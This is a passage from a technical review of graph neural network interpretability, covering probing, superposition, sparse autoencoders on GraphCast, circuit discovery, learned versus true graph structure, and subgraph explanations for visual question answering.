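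2. The model adds the value of the node where each edge starts to the value of that edge.
3. Each node's new value is the sum of the values of its incoming edges.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 once.
5. The final value of the context node is the graph score, which the model adds to a score from the language model.

Suppose the question is "Where would you find a child at a desk?" and the possible answers include "classroom" and "beach". ConceptNet might link both the child and the desk to the classroom, but only the child to the beach. The model stores every link as two edges, one in each direction. The soft counts in this example are invented: 0.3 for each "at location" edge, 0.1 for each edge into the context node, and 0 for each edge out of it.

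| | Classroom | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Child after first round | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Desk after first round | 0.3 | 0 |
| Answer after first round | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Context node after second round | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.5 | 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9 |

The graph therefore favours "classroom" by 0.6. Adding up the soft counts of all the edges gives the same scores: three at 0.1 and four at 0.3 for "classroom", and three at 0.1 and two at 0.3 for "beach". The scores match because, when every entity has exactly one edge to the context node, two rounds of message passing count each edge once. The graph score is then a weighted count of edge types.

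The Graph Soft Counter has about 3,000 learnable parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph module. Neither figure includes the language model. Wang and colleagues also tested a counter that they made by hand. It counts how often each combination of relation and node types occurs, and a small network converts the counts into a score. These are the accuracies on test questions, in percent:

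| Model | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | OpenBookQA with extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 68.69 | 64.80 | 78.40 |
| MHGRN | 71.11 | 66.85 | 80.6 |
| QA-GNN | 73.41 | 67.80 | 82.77 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 74.48 | 70.33 | 86.67 |
| Hand-made counter, single edges | 73.62 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hand-made counter, two-step paths | 74.13 | Not reported | Not reported |

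In the last column, the language model also receives science facts as text. The scores are higher than those in Raman and colleagues' experiments, which used a weaker language model.

The Graph Soft Counter had the highest accuracy in every column, but some of its leads are small. On CommonsenseQA's official leaderboard, it scored 76.2% and QA-GNN scored 76.1%. On OpenBookQA without the extra text, QA-GNN's developers originally reported 70.53%, slightly more than the counter's 70.33%. Wang and colleagues recalculated QA-GNN's figure because its developers had chosen which version of their model to report by its score on the test questions.

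The counter also did best with only the entities mentioned in the question and answer. Adding up to 256 nodes from ConceptNet didn't help, so long chains of facts seem unnecessary for doing well on these questions.

### Do the larger models count too?

Wang and colleagues suggest that existing GNN modules for question answering may only do simple reasoning such as counting. The counter's accuracy shows that counting is enough to do well on the benchmarks, but it doesn't establish that the existing modules work this way, because two models can score equally well and work differently. Only the pruning results are evidence of what the larger models compute, and they come from retrained versions of those models.

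The counter's correct answers also overlapped more with those of QA-GNN and MHGRN than with those of a model without a graph. This is weak evidence, because even two runs of the counter both answered correctly on only 69% of questions.

A direct test would rearrange the edges in QA-GNN's graph while keeping the number of each type the same. In the example, the desk's link to the classroom could become a second link from the child. If the trained model only counts edge types, its answers shouldn't change. Raman and colleagues swapped relation labels across all of ConceptNet, but that can't show whether the model only counts edge types, because it also changes how many edges of each type a question's graph contains.

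The counter is itself a graph model, and it is very interpretable because anyone can print the soft counts and work out exactly how the graph affected an answer. For tasks like these, a simple graph model can therefore be more accurate and easier to understand than a complicated one.

Even so, people could misread its numbers. The model doesn't receive the names of the entities, so "child" and "classroom" matter only because they determine which edges ConceptNet returns. Any other question entity and answer entity joined by "at location" would have the same effect. Wang and colleagues also list the 30 edge types with the highest soft counts and describe higher counts as more important. The top nine all join two entities from the question, with soft counts as high as 0.96, while the highest for an edge between a question entity and an answer entity is 0.31. But the entities in the question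 are normally the same for every possible answer, so edges between them add the same amount to every score and don't affect which answer scores highest.

### Probing the vectors of molecules

Most GNNs can't be reduced to one number per node, so researchers use probes to find out what their vectors contain. In *Probing Graph Representations*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) probed models trained to predict an electronic property of molecules. They froze each model and collected its vectors for 100,000 molecules. They then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a vector's entries, to predict other molecular properties, and tested the probes on 20,000 more molecules.

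Some of these properties were functional groups, which are groups of atoms with characteristic chemical effects. Others described the molecule's three-dimensional shape, which the models never received. The researchers tested two ordinary GNNs (GCN and GIN) and four graph transformers, which use attention to pass information more widely across a graph. Their most informative control was to probe the same networks before training, when the weights were still random:

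| Model | Functional groups, untrained | Functional groups, trained | Shape, untrained | Shape, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90.5 | 92.5 | – | – |
| GIN | 89.7 | 79.9 | – | – |
| Graphormer | 97.5 | 96.5 | −0.28 | 0.42 |
| GRPE | 99.6 | 99.5 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GraphGPS | 98.1 | 97.1 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| TokenGT | 96.3 | 99.3 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

For functional groups, a score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For shape, the score is $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The shape probes didn't give usable results for GCN and GIN.

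Four of the six models did better on functional groups before training than after it, by margins that ranged from slight to large. Graphormer scored 97 after training and 97.5 with random weights, so the first score is not proof that it had learned chemistry. The atoms' input features already contain much of the information, including whether an atom is part of a ring, and a probe that used only the sum of these features scored 84.4. Message passing with random weights mixes the features without destroying them, and the probe learns to decode the mixture. The results for shape are better evidence of learning, because three of the four graph transformers improved greatly with training.

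The researchers also made pairs of molecules that differed only in one functional group. Removing a nitro group, for example, shifted the vectors of different molecules in similar directions, and a probe trained on these pairs scored 0.99 out of 1. Because the pairs differ only in that group, the probe can't succeed by detecting other features that usually occur alongside it.

### Readable properties that the model may not use

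Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024) argue in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?* for the stronger conclusion that a property is useful for a model's task if a probe can read it from the model's vectors.

In one of their tasks, a GNN had to recognise graphs containing both a 3×3 grid and a house shape, rather than just one of them. A grid contains four squares and a house one, so a graph with both has five. The number of squares was generally the easiest to read of all the properties they probed, which they take as confirmation that the square count was the property of interest for the task.

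But the number of squares is closely related to the label. Suppose half the graphs contain both shapes, a quarter only a house and a quarter only a grid. If a vector contained only the correct label, a probe could predict 5 squares for graphs with both shapes and 2.5 for the others. That alone would give an $R^2$ of about 0.58. A high score could therefore mean that the model counted squares, or it could partly reflect that the model solved the task in some other way.

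They also probed a model that predicts whether drugs are toxic. The average number of bonds per atom was easy to read from earlier layers, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.81, and they connect this with chemical knowledge about toxicity. But in the final layer, the probe for this average failed to converge, and none of the other five listed properties scored above 0.07. The model may have used these properties and then discarded them, or it may never have used them. The average might also be readable from an untrained network, since adding up messages from neighbours is close to counting them.

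A model can contain information it doesn't use. Suppose the prediction is $y=w^{\top}h$, where $h$ is an internal vector and $w$ contains the output weights. If $h=(h_1,h_2)$ and $w=(1,0)$, the prediction is $h_1$, so a property stored only in $h_2$ has no effect on it, even though a probe can read that property perfectly. A network may also use a property that a linear probe can't read because its form is too complicated.

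Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, citing work showing that language models can encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers would have to change or remove it in the vectors and check whether the prediction changes.

### Concepts that share a direction

Removing one property without affecting others can be difficult. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) studied how GNNs store several concepts in the same vector, using networks trained on artificial graphs containing triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons. One label required a triangle and a hexagon, and the other a square and a pentagon. The node vectors had 16 entries, more than enough to give each of the four shapes its own direction.

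For each shape, the researchers used probes to find the direction that best indicated whether a node was part of it. They trained each type of network 250 times and checked whether any two directions were almost the same or almost opposite (an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9). When the networks averaged the node vectors to represent the whole graph, at least one pair of directions met this threshold in 88% of runs for GCN, 64% for GAT and 44% for GIN. The directions for shapes of similar size, such as triangles and squares, overlapped most often. Many of the networks were still very accurate, because later stages could separate the shapes.

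Removing the "triangle" direction from such a network would also remove most of the "square" direction, so any change in the prediction could come from either. Taking the largest value in each position instead of the average reduced the overlap, though only slightly for GAT and GIN. These experiments used only synthetic graphs without images or text. Overlap could be at least as common in a multimodal graph, where one node vector may have to represent an object, its colour, its surroundings and part of a question.

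### Changing a hurricane inside a weather model

Sparse autoencoders are a common method for separating overlapping concepts. They rewrite each internal vector $v$ as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set:

$$v\approx b+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j w_j,\qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } \alpha_j \text{ non-zero}$$

Each direction $w_j$ is called a feature, and $\alpha_j$ measures how active it is. Training the autoencoder doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers interpret them afterwards.

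*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applied this to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather-forecasting GNN. GraphCast passes messages between 40,962 points around the globe and represents each point with 512 numbers. The autoencoder had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active for each point.

One feature was active mainly in tropical cyclones. As a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for the best single entry of GraphCast's vectors. The researchers then strengthened or weakened the feature while GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida over ten days, and the forecast hurricane became stronger or weaker accordingly. With moderate changes, wind speed and air pressure stayed in the physical balance expected around a hurricane, but increasing the feature by 50% produced an unrealistic runaway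 storm. Other cyclones responded similarly.

This is much better evidence than a probe alone, because changing the feature changed the forecast in the expected way. Other features in the same study have less support. Two follow Arctic and Antarctic sea ice extent, which GraphCast doesn't receive as input, but MacMillan and Ouellette say they have shown only a correlation. Features from an untrained GraphCast also had daily and seasonal cycles, so such cycles don't show that the model learned anything. Some features followed the layout of GraphCast's grid instead of the weather.

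*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies a related autoencoder to a graph transformer that designs molecules. It compares the resulting factors with chemical properties such as polarity. These comparisons also show only correlation. An experiment like the one on Hurricane Ida would be needed to show that the model uses the factors.

### A complete circuit in a small GNN

A more ambitious goal is to find a circuit, a small set of connections inside the network that performs a particular computation. The attention graphs of El and colleagues trace how information moves between nodes of the input, whereas a circuit consists of connections between the network's own neurons. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, searched for circuits in a GNN trained to find shortest distances from a starting node. The standard method for this, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, repeats one step:

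$$d_v\leftarrow\min_{u\in N(v)}\big(d_u+w_{uv}\big)$$

Here $d_v$ is the current estimate of the distance to node $v$, and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The GNN had two layers, which correspond to two steps.

To find the important connections, the researchers compared each graph with a corrupted version in which every edge had length zero and the starting values were reversed. They estimated the importance of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ by multiplying the change in neuron $i$ by the sensitivity of the output to neuron $j$, then averaging over the nodes. They joined the highest-scoring connections into complete paths from input to output.

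The resulting circuit used 10 of the network's 18,240 connections. On its own, it had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Without it, the network's error rose to about 21,871. The circuit was therefore sufficient and necessary. It also matched the solution that earlier theoretical work had predicted.

The researchers then trained a network to do a second task as well, which was to decide whether a node could be reached from the start. It was 100% accurate on the test graphs. But the circuit showed that it didn't search for a path separately. It reused the internal distance $x$ from the first task:

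$$\text{reachability score}=-0.2927\,x+2.6463$$

This score becomes negative when $x$ exceeds about 9. The network should therefore treat a node as unreachable if the only path to it includes a very long edge. The test graphs hadn't exposed this error, but it is easy to predict from the formula.

These networks were unusually easy to analyse because the researchers knew the correct algorithm and because training pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. In a larger network trained on seven algorithms, the circuits were less tidy, but related algorithms shared many connections.

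### The gap in multimodal research

Comparable studies of multimodal GNNs, including those that process scene graphs, seem to be scarce. The closest recent work is on other kinds of model. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) trains linear probes on vision-language models that read diagrams, with separate probes for the vision encoder and for the image and text parts of the language model. As its title indicates, a model can contain information and still answer incorrectly. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) analyses how graph language models, which are language models that take graphs as input, work internally.

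GraphVQA would suit a similar study because it claims that its intermediate states follow a chain from the hamburger to the girl to the red tray. Researchers could train a probe to read which object the chain has reached after each round of message passing. If the probe succeeded, they could replace the girl's vector midway with that of another girl in the picture who is beside a blue tray. If the model follows the chain, its answer should change to the blue tray.

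As controls, the probe would need to be run on an untrained GNN, as in the study of molecules, and on the vectors that enter the graph module. The second control matters especially for multimodal models because large pretrained networks often produce those vectors. If a probe can already detect "holding" in the vector of an image region, detecting it again after message passing doesn't show that the graph contributed anything.

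## Comparing learned connections with known relations

When researchers already know how things are related, they can compare the edges a model learned with the true ones to test directly whether its edges represent relations. Most of these comparisons use citation networks, web pages and physics simulations, and there is less evidence about multimodal models.

### Free attention and the given graph

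El and colleagues compared learned attention with the given graph on seven datasets. Cora and Citeseer are networks of papers linked by citations, and the task is to predict each paper's topic. Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia articles linked by hyperlinks, and the task is to predict each article's traffic. The other three contain web pages from the universities of Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, and the task is to predict each page's type. The nodes' features describe only text, so none of the datasets is multimodal.

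The researchers built four versions of the same network that differ only in how nodes attend to each other:

- Fixed local attention covers only neighbours, with weights set by a formula.
- Learned local attention also covers only neighbours, but the network learns the weights.
- Biased attention covers every node, but adds a bonus to the score of nearby ones: 1 for a neighbour, 0.5 for a node two steps away, and so on.
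- Free attention covers every node and receives no information about the edges.

Each network had one or two layers, with one or two attention heads per layer. To get a single graph, El and colleagues averaged the heads within each layer and then multiplied the layers' matrices, as in the earlier calculation for the dog. Suppose page A links to page B, and B links to page C. With local attention, the averaged weights in the two layers might be

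$$P_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8&0\\0.1&0.2&0.7\\0&0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.9&0\\0.5&0.2&0.3\\0&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row gives the weights one page places on A, B and C. The 0.7 in $P_1$ could be the average of 0.6 in one head and 0.8 in the other. A's row in the product is 0.1 × (0.2, 0.8, 0) + 0.9 × (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) = (0.11, 0.26, 0.63). The full product is

$$P_2P_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.11&0.26&0.63\\0.12&0.62&0.26\\0.05&0.40&0.55\end{pmatrix}$$

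A's largest weight is now on C, although A and C are not linked and neither layer passed anything directly between them.

El and colleagues then kept only the entries above a threshold, chosen so that the result had about as many edges as the given graph. A threshold of 0.6 would turn A's weight on C into an edge. In a two-layer network, the learned graph can therefore differ from the given one even if the network used nothing but the given edges. Networks with one layer allow a cleaner comparison. These are the results for one layer and two heads, in percent:

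| Dataset | Agreement expected by chance | Agreement, free | Agreement, biased | Accuracy, free | Accuracy, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.14 | 0.38 | 61.58 | 69 | 84 |
| Citeseer | 0.08 | 0.69 | 41.51 | 69 | 74 |
| Chameleon | 0.70 | 0.72 | 58.63 | 50 | 58 |
| Squirrel | 0.80 | 0.07 | 86.31 | 36 | 41 |
| Cornell | 0.89 | 0.85 | 61.38 | 71 | 67 |
| Texas | 0.97 | 1.22 | 58.31 | 78 | 78 |
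| Wisconsin | 0.82 | 0.95 | 58.78 | 80 | 78 |

Agreement is the F1 score, which for two graphs with the same number of edges is the share of edges they have in common. The chance column gives the share expected if one graph's edges were placed at random, which is the number of edges in each graph divided by the number of possible edges.

Free attention tended not to follow the given graph. Its agreement was close to chance on most datasets, and the highest score for any number of layers and heads was 3.69%. Biased attention scored between 28% and 86%, but this is weak evidence that the network discovered the links, because the bonus already encoded where they were.

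### Similar accuracy from different graphs

On Texas, the free and biased networks were equally accurate but had very different graphs. About 58% of the biased network's edges were hyperlinks, compared with about 1% of the free network's. Since the two graphs were about the same size, at least 57% of the biased network's edges must be missing from the free network's graph.

In the biased networks, nodes mostly attended to themselves, while in the free networks, a few "reference nodes" received a lot of attention from all the others. El and colleagues suggest that the free networks may classify a page by comparing it with these reference nodes, but they haven't tested this.

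This is a problem for anyone who trains one model and presents its graph as the structure of the task. They might conclude from the free network that a few central pages organise the whole site, or from the biased network that each page is best understood on its own, and they could cite the same 78% accuracy for either conclusion. A learned graph describes the model that produced it. To show that it also describes the task, researchers would need evidence that other accurate models depend on the same connections.

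The Texas result is somewhat uncertain because the dataset has only 183 pages, about 55 of them used for testing, and the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 4 to 7 points.

The mismatch in the first finding isn't necessarily an error, because the given graph need not be the relation that matters for the task. In the Texas dataset, on average only 6.5% of a page's neighbours belong to the same category as the page. Hyperlinks are therefore a poor guide to the category, and a network that ignores them may lose nothing. Experiments that replaced molecules' bonds with a Cayley graph also suggest that a given graph is sometimes unnecessary.

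On Cora, however, 82.5% of a paper's neighbours share its topic, and the free network was 15 points less accurate than the biased one. It had failed to find a useful relation. When a learned graph differs from the given one, a reader also needs to know how accurate the model would be with the given edges to tell which of these has happened.

### Recovering springs from motion

The best evidence in favour of learned graphs comes from simulated physical systems, where the true connections are known exactly. Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, simulated particles with invisible springs between some of them. Their model, NRI, must infer which pairs have a spring from the particles' positions and velocities over 49 time steps.

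NRI has two parts. The encoder passes messages between all pairs of particles and gives each pair a probability for every edge type, such as "spring" or "no spring". The decoder predicts how the particles will move next. It has a separate small network for each edge type, so the type assigned to a pair determines how one particle influences the other. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

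where $x$ is the observed motion and $z$ the edge types. The first term rewards accurate predictions of the motion. The second penalises edge probabilities $q$ that differ from a prior $p(z)$, which researchers can set to favour graphs with few edges. The model never receives the true connections during training.

A spring hardly changes a particle's velocity over a single time step, so the decoder could predict well without using the edges. Kipf and colleagues therefore made it predict ten steps in a row from its own previous predictions, so that the errors from not using the edges would build up.

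They also tested electrically charged particles, which attract or repel each other, and Kuramoto oscillators, which influence the rhythm of the oscillators they are connected to. In each system the two edge types were equally likely, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the percentages of edges that each method identified correctly:

| Objects | Method | Springs | Charged particles | Oscillators |
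|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correlation between paths | 52.4 | 55.8 | 62.8 |
| 5 | NRI | 99.9 | 82.1 | 96.0 |
| 5 | Encoder trained on the true edges | 99.9 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| 10 | Correlation between paths | 50.4 | 51.4 | 59.3 |
| 10 | NRI | 98.4 | 70.8 | 75.7 |
| 10 | Encoder trained on the true edges | 98.8 | 94.6 | 97.1 |

NRI found almost all the springs because predicting the motion depended on them. With five particles, its error after ten steps was about 500 times lower than that of a version that treated all pairs alike. Charged particles that are far apart barely affect each other, so mistakes about those pairs add little to the prediction error. NRI got about 18% of the edges between charged particles wrong, but its ten-step error was only 6% higher than that of a model given the true graph.

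Kipf and colleagues also applied NRI to recordings of a person walking, with 31 joints as nodes. They found that using the skeleton as the graph was "quite suboptimal" for prediction. One of the learned edge types mostly connected a hand to the other extremities, especially the opposite hand. This supports the reply about Texas, because bones are real connections but may not be the most useful ones for predicting how someone walks.

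The same experiment shows how much a learned graph can depend on the researchers' choices. Models with two and four edge types gave almost identical results, so predictive accuracy didn't determine which graphs were published. Kipf and colleagues published drawings from the version with four types and a prior that strongly favours missing edges, which they considered more interpretable.

### Where recovery breaks down

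Later tests found that NRI's success depends heavily on the data. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Structural Inference Methods for Interacting Dynamical Systems with Synthetic Data*, compared 13 methods on simulated systems with 11 kinds of graph, modelled on real ones such as food webs and social networks. The scores below measure how well a method ranks true edges above false ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

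| Nodes | NRI, springs | NRI, simulated brain activity | Partial correlation, simulated brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.4 | 65.7 | 93.2 |
| 30 | 86.4 | 61.1 | 93.6 |
| 50 | 85.4 | 57.5 | 93.3 |
| 100 | 80.5 | 56.9 | 92.5 |

Each node has four numbers per time step in the spring data (two for position and two for velocity) but only one in the simulated brain data, where a simple statistic recovered the graph far better than NRI did. NRI and the other deep learning methods also became less accurate as the researchers added noise. Methods generally did worse on densely connected graphs, which suggests that learned connections may be less accurate in image models that connect each region to many others.

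It also matters whether the graph stays the same across recordings. In *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested methods on data in which every recording came from the same graph. NRI scored between 0.50 and 0.86 with ten nodes, where 0.50 is chance. The researchers attribute this to NRI inferring a new graph for each recording, even though the recordings all shared one.

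Their own method, NOGI, learns one graph for all the recordings and assumes that the system changes continuously, in roughly this form:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=F(x_i)+\sum_j A_{ji}\,G(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $F$ describes how node $i$ would change on its own, and $G$ describes the influence of node $j$. If $A_{ji}$ is zero, $j$ has no direct effect on $i$. NOGI scored at least 0.98 on all eight 100-node systems.

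The continuous-time form helps when observations are far apart, because an influence can then travel from C through B to A between two observations. A model that predicts the next observation in one step can reproduce this only by adding a false edge from C to A, much like the one in the three-page example. When Sun and colleagues kept only every fiftieth observation of the springs, NOGI scored 0.95 on a stricter measure that penalises false edges more heavily, while a version without continuous time scored 0.85. Noise was harder to overcome, and for simulated neurons none of the three methods they compared recovered the graph at any noise level.

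The most important result for multimodal models is that good predictions are poor evidence that a model's edges are correct, even when a true graph exists. On a simulated gene network with 100 nodes, MTGNN, a general forecasting model that learns its own graph, had the lowest typical error (RMSE), at 0.0027 against 0.0036 for NOGI. But MTGNN's graph scored 0.50, no better than chance, while NOGI's was perfect. When the researchers gave NOGI the true graph instead of letting it learn one, its error rose to 0.0105.

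These methods also generally assume that the data include every object, as *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (2026) points out. This is often false for photographs. If two dogs are looking at a person just outside the frame, a model might connect the dogs to each other because it has no node for the person.

Two other differences make a model less likely to recover the true relations from photographs than from the spring simulations. A particle's position and velocity describe only that particle, but an image region's vector can already contain information about its surroundings, so the model may not need an edge to supply that information. NRI also has to predict every particle's motion, so an error about one spring affects many predictions, but a question-answering model typically learns from one answer per question, which may depend on only one or two relations or on none.

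### Links between objects in photographs

Researchers have compared the connections learned by some image-only models with known relations between objects. Relation Networks, for example, use attention between image regions to detect objects. Wang, Samari and colleagues (2019) found in *FAN* that such networks tend to give high weights to shifted or rescaled boxes around the same object. These weights help locate the object but don't represent a relation between two different objects.

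They measured the share $M$ of all attention that falls on pairs of objects from different categories, such as a dog and a frisbee. On test images it was only 1.3%. They then added a term to the training objective that rewards a larger share:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{detection}}-\lambda\,(1-M)^2\log M$$

This raised the share to 45.9%. The low original figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share equal attention would give. The network compares 300 boxes per image, or 90,000 ordered pairs, and many boxes may contain no object.

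In a later version of the work, *Affinity Graph Supervision for Visual Recognition* (Wang, Samari and colleagues, 2020), the extra term raised the share of relations that appeared among the 5,000 most strongly weighted pairs from 43.5% to 69.9%. The score for detecting objects rose only from 79.3 to 79.9. As with the Texas web pages, networks that did the task about equally well had learned very different connections.

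The measure is lenient. For this test, any two objects from different categories counted as related, even if they were at opposite ends of the picture. Several boxes can also cover the same object. If two objects had five suitable boxes each, 25 pairs would count as a match. Choosing 5,000 of the 90,000 pairs at random would include at least one of those 25 about 76% of the time, so the 43.5% may be no better than chance.

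A stricter comparison used relations that people had annotated in Visual Genome. With the extra term based only on object categories, the network found as many of these relations as Relation Proposal Networks, an earlier system trained on the annotations. When the network was also trained on the annotations, it found about 25% more relations than the earlier system. Attention can therefore learn to match human judgements if it is trained to. But that match results from the supervision, so it doesn't support the claim that a model discovers such relations by itself.

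The extra term also made the model better at recognising types of scene. Accuracy was 77.1% with attention learned only from detecting objects and 80.2% with the extra term. Pooling the regions' features without attention gave 78.0%. Links between different objects seem to help with recognising a scene, though they make little difference to detecting the objects in it.

All these tests check only whether two objects are linked. They don't check whether the model distinguishes "holding" from "behind", or identifies who is holding what. A model with symmetric edge scores, like that of Norcliffe-Brown and colleagues, could do well on them without representing the direction of any relation.

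### Multimodal models

Models that answer questions about images should ideally connect different objects for different questions. *Language-Conditioned Graph Networks for Relational Reasoning* (2019) measures this on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with ten questions per image. For each node, the researchers counted how many different nodes sent it the most strongly weighted message across the ten questions. The average was 6.4, so the edges depend on the question.

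That figure measures how much the edges vary, not whether they are correct. Choosing one of ten nodes at random for each question would give an average of about 6.5. A program generates CLEVR's scenes, so the true relations are known and allow a better test. If the question is about the cube to the left of a red ball, the researchers could check how often the cube's strongest message comes from the ball, and compare that rate with random choice.

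*Relation-Aware Graph Attention Network for Visual Question Answering* (2019) makes a stronger claim about its model, ReGAT, which can use either labelled relations or "implicit" ones learned as attention weights. The paper says that the implicit relations capture "both spatial and semantic interactions", and supports this with drawings of attention to the most important region. The claim could be tested by measuring how often strong implicit connections coincide with labelled ones across the whole dataset. Because the attention might simply favour nearby regions, a useful control would be object pairs that are equally close together but have no labelled relation.

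The caption annotations in Flickr30k could serve as the known relations between words and image regions. A fair test would have to exclude models that received those annotations as their graph. It should also use images with several objects of the same kind, so that recognising the kind of object isn't enough to find the right region.

Medical graphs vary in how well they can be tested this way. For brain graphs, researchers can simulate activity from a known network. Across 27 such simulations, NOGI scored 0.96 on average, where 0.50 is chance. This result is encouraging, but it comes from simulated data with only one kind of signal. Patient graphs may have no single correct set of edges to compare with, because the edges depend on the chosen measure of similarity.

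Even without known relations, researchers can check whether a model learns the same graph each time they train it. If the graphs differ, at least some edges reflect the training run more than the data. Even when a true graph exists, some runs can recover it better than others. For oscillators observed at every tenth time step, NOGI averaged 0.89 on the stricter measure over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

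Comparisons between training runs also need to account for chance agreement. In the question-answering model of Norcliffe-Brown and colleagues, each of the 36 regions keeps 16 connections, so two random graphs would share about 44% of their edges. If two runs shared 60%, the agreement beyond chance would be (0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical graphs. On Cora, where chance agreement is 0.14%, the same 60% would be strong evidence that the runs had learned the same connections.

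## What people make of graph explanations

An edge can match a true relation and influence the prediction but still be useless to the person looking at it. In some studies, participants report whether they like an explanation or whether it makes them trust the model more. In others, they judge relevance, for example whether the highlighted objects relate to the question. A harder test is to give participants a task, such as predicting the model's answer or spotting its mistakes, and measure whether the explanation helps. An explanation can get good ratings and fail this test, because people may learn nothing about the model from a tidy picture.

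Most studies of graph explanations collect ratings, including the most detailed one on a multimodal model.

### Answering from a few objects

Tilli and Vu (2024), in *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering*, built self-explainable GNNs that receive a question and a scene graph, but not the photograph itself. Each model selects a fixed number of objects, $k$, and answers from the subgraph they form. It chooses them by giving every object a score:

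$$\theta_i=\frac{q^{\top}h_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $q$ is the question's vector, $h_i$ is the vector of object $i$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. The model keeps the $k$ objects with the highest scores and masks the rest. If the dog scores 1.2, the person 0.9, the frisbee 0.7 and a tree 0.1, a model with $k=2$ keeps the dog and the person.

This all-or-nothing choice makes training difficult. Raising the frisbee's score from 0.7 to 0.8 doesn't change the selection, so the ordinary gradient is zero. A method called IMLE estimates a gradient by comparing the current selection with a more helpful one:

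$$\nabla_{\theta}L\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\big[\mathrm{top}_k(\theta+\epsilon)-\mathrm{top}_k(\theta'+\epsilon)\big],\qquad \theta'=\theta-\lambda\nabla_z L$$

$L$ is the error in the answer, $z$ has a 1 for each selected object and a 0 for the rest, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the right answer is "frisbee" and the adjusted scores $\theta'$ are 0.8 for the dog, 0.9 for the person and 1.2 for the frisbee. Without the noise, the new selection is the person and the frisbee. Subtracting the new selection from the old one gives +1 for the dog and −1 for the frisbee, so training lowers the dog's score and raises the frisbee's.

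Tilli and Vu compared IMLE with AIMLE, which adjusts $\lambda$ automatically, and SIMPLE, which works with each object's probability of being in the selection. They left out a further method whose accuracy was only about 31%. These are the averages on GQA with annotated scene graphs, in percent:

| Method | Accuracy | Answer co-occurrence | Question co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 92.14 | – | – |
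| AIMLE | 93.34 | 92.66 | 80.86 |
| SIMPLE | 91.05 | 84.47 | 73.56 |
| IMLE | 81.13 | 65.15 | 72.88 |

AIMLE's lead over the model without selection depends on the training settings. With the smallest batches (the sets of examples processed in each training step), the model without selection scored 94.57% and AIMLE scored between 94.17% and 94.61%. The model without selection has a lower average than AIMLE because its accuracy fell to 89.36% with the largest batches. The results therefore show that a model can select a few objects with little loss of accuracy, but not that selection improves accuracy.

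### Matching words

The last two columns of the table are token co-occurrence scores, which serve as automatic measures of an explanation's quality:

$$P_A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[a_i\in s_i],\qquad P_Q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|Q_i\cap s_i|}{|Q_i|}$$

For each of $n$ questions, $s_i$ contains the words attached to the selected objects, $a_i$ is the answer, and $Q_i$ contains the relevant words of the question. For example, in the question "What is the person next to the dog holding?", the relevant words are "person" and "dog", and the answer is "frisbee". Selecting the person and the frisbee gives an answer score of 1 and a question score of 0.5. Selecting the person and the dog gives an answer score of 0 and a question score of 1.

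Both scores measure relevance, so they would be the same if the model had ignored the selected objects or had selected a different frisbee that was lying on the grass. The answer score can't assess explanations for yes-or-no questions, since no object is called "yes". A model could most easily use its selection as a code for the answer on those questions.

Tilli and Vu introduced these scores in an earlier paper. They used the scores and human evaluation to compare the subgraphs of an IMLE-based model with those of post-hoc explainers. Such a comparison can penalise an explainer for being faithful, because if a model answers from irrelevant objects, an explainer that correctly highlights them will get low scores.

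### Can discarded objects still influence the answer?

As with other self-explainable GNNs, these subgraphs may be unfaithful if the model mixes each vector $h_i$ with its neighbours' vectors before it selects nodes. Masking the frisbee would then leave information about it in the person's vector. Tilli and Vu describe how the model scores and masks the nodes but don't say whether this mixing happens first, as it does in GraphVQA.

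Some results suggest that the model can use information that the objects it selects don't show. With three objects and the smallest batches, SIMPLE answered 89.63% of questions correctly, although its answer co-occurrence was only 48.82%. With the largest batches, co-occurrence was 95.40%, so the missing words were usually available in the scene graph. The small-batch model must often have reached the right answer without selecting the object that named it. It may have guessed from the question, used mixed vectors, or learned a code like those in the theorem about anchor sets.

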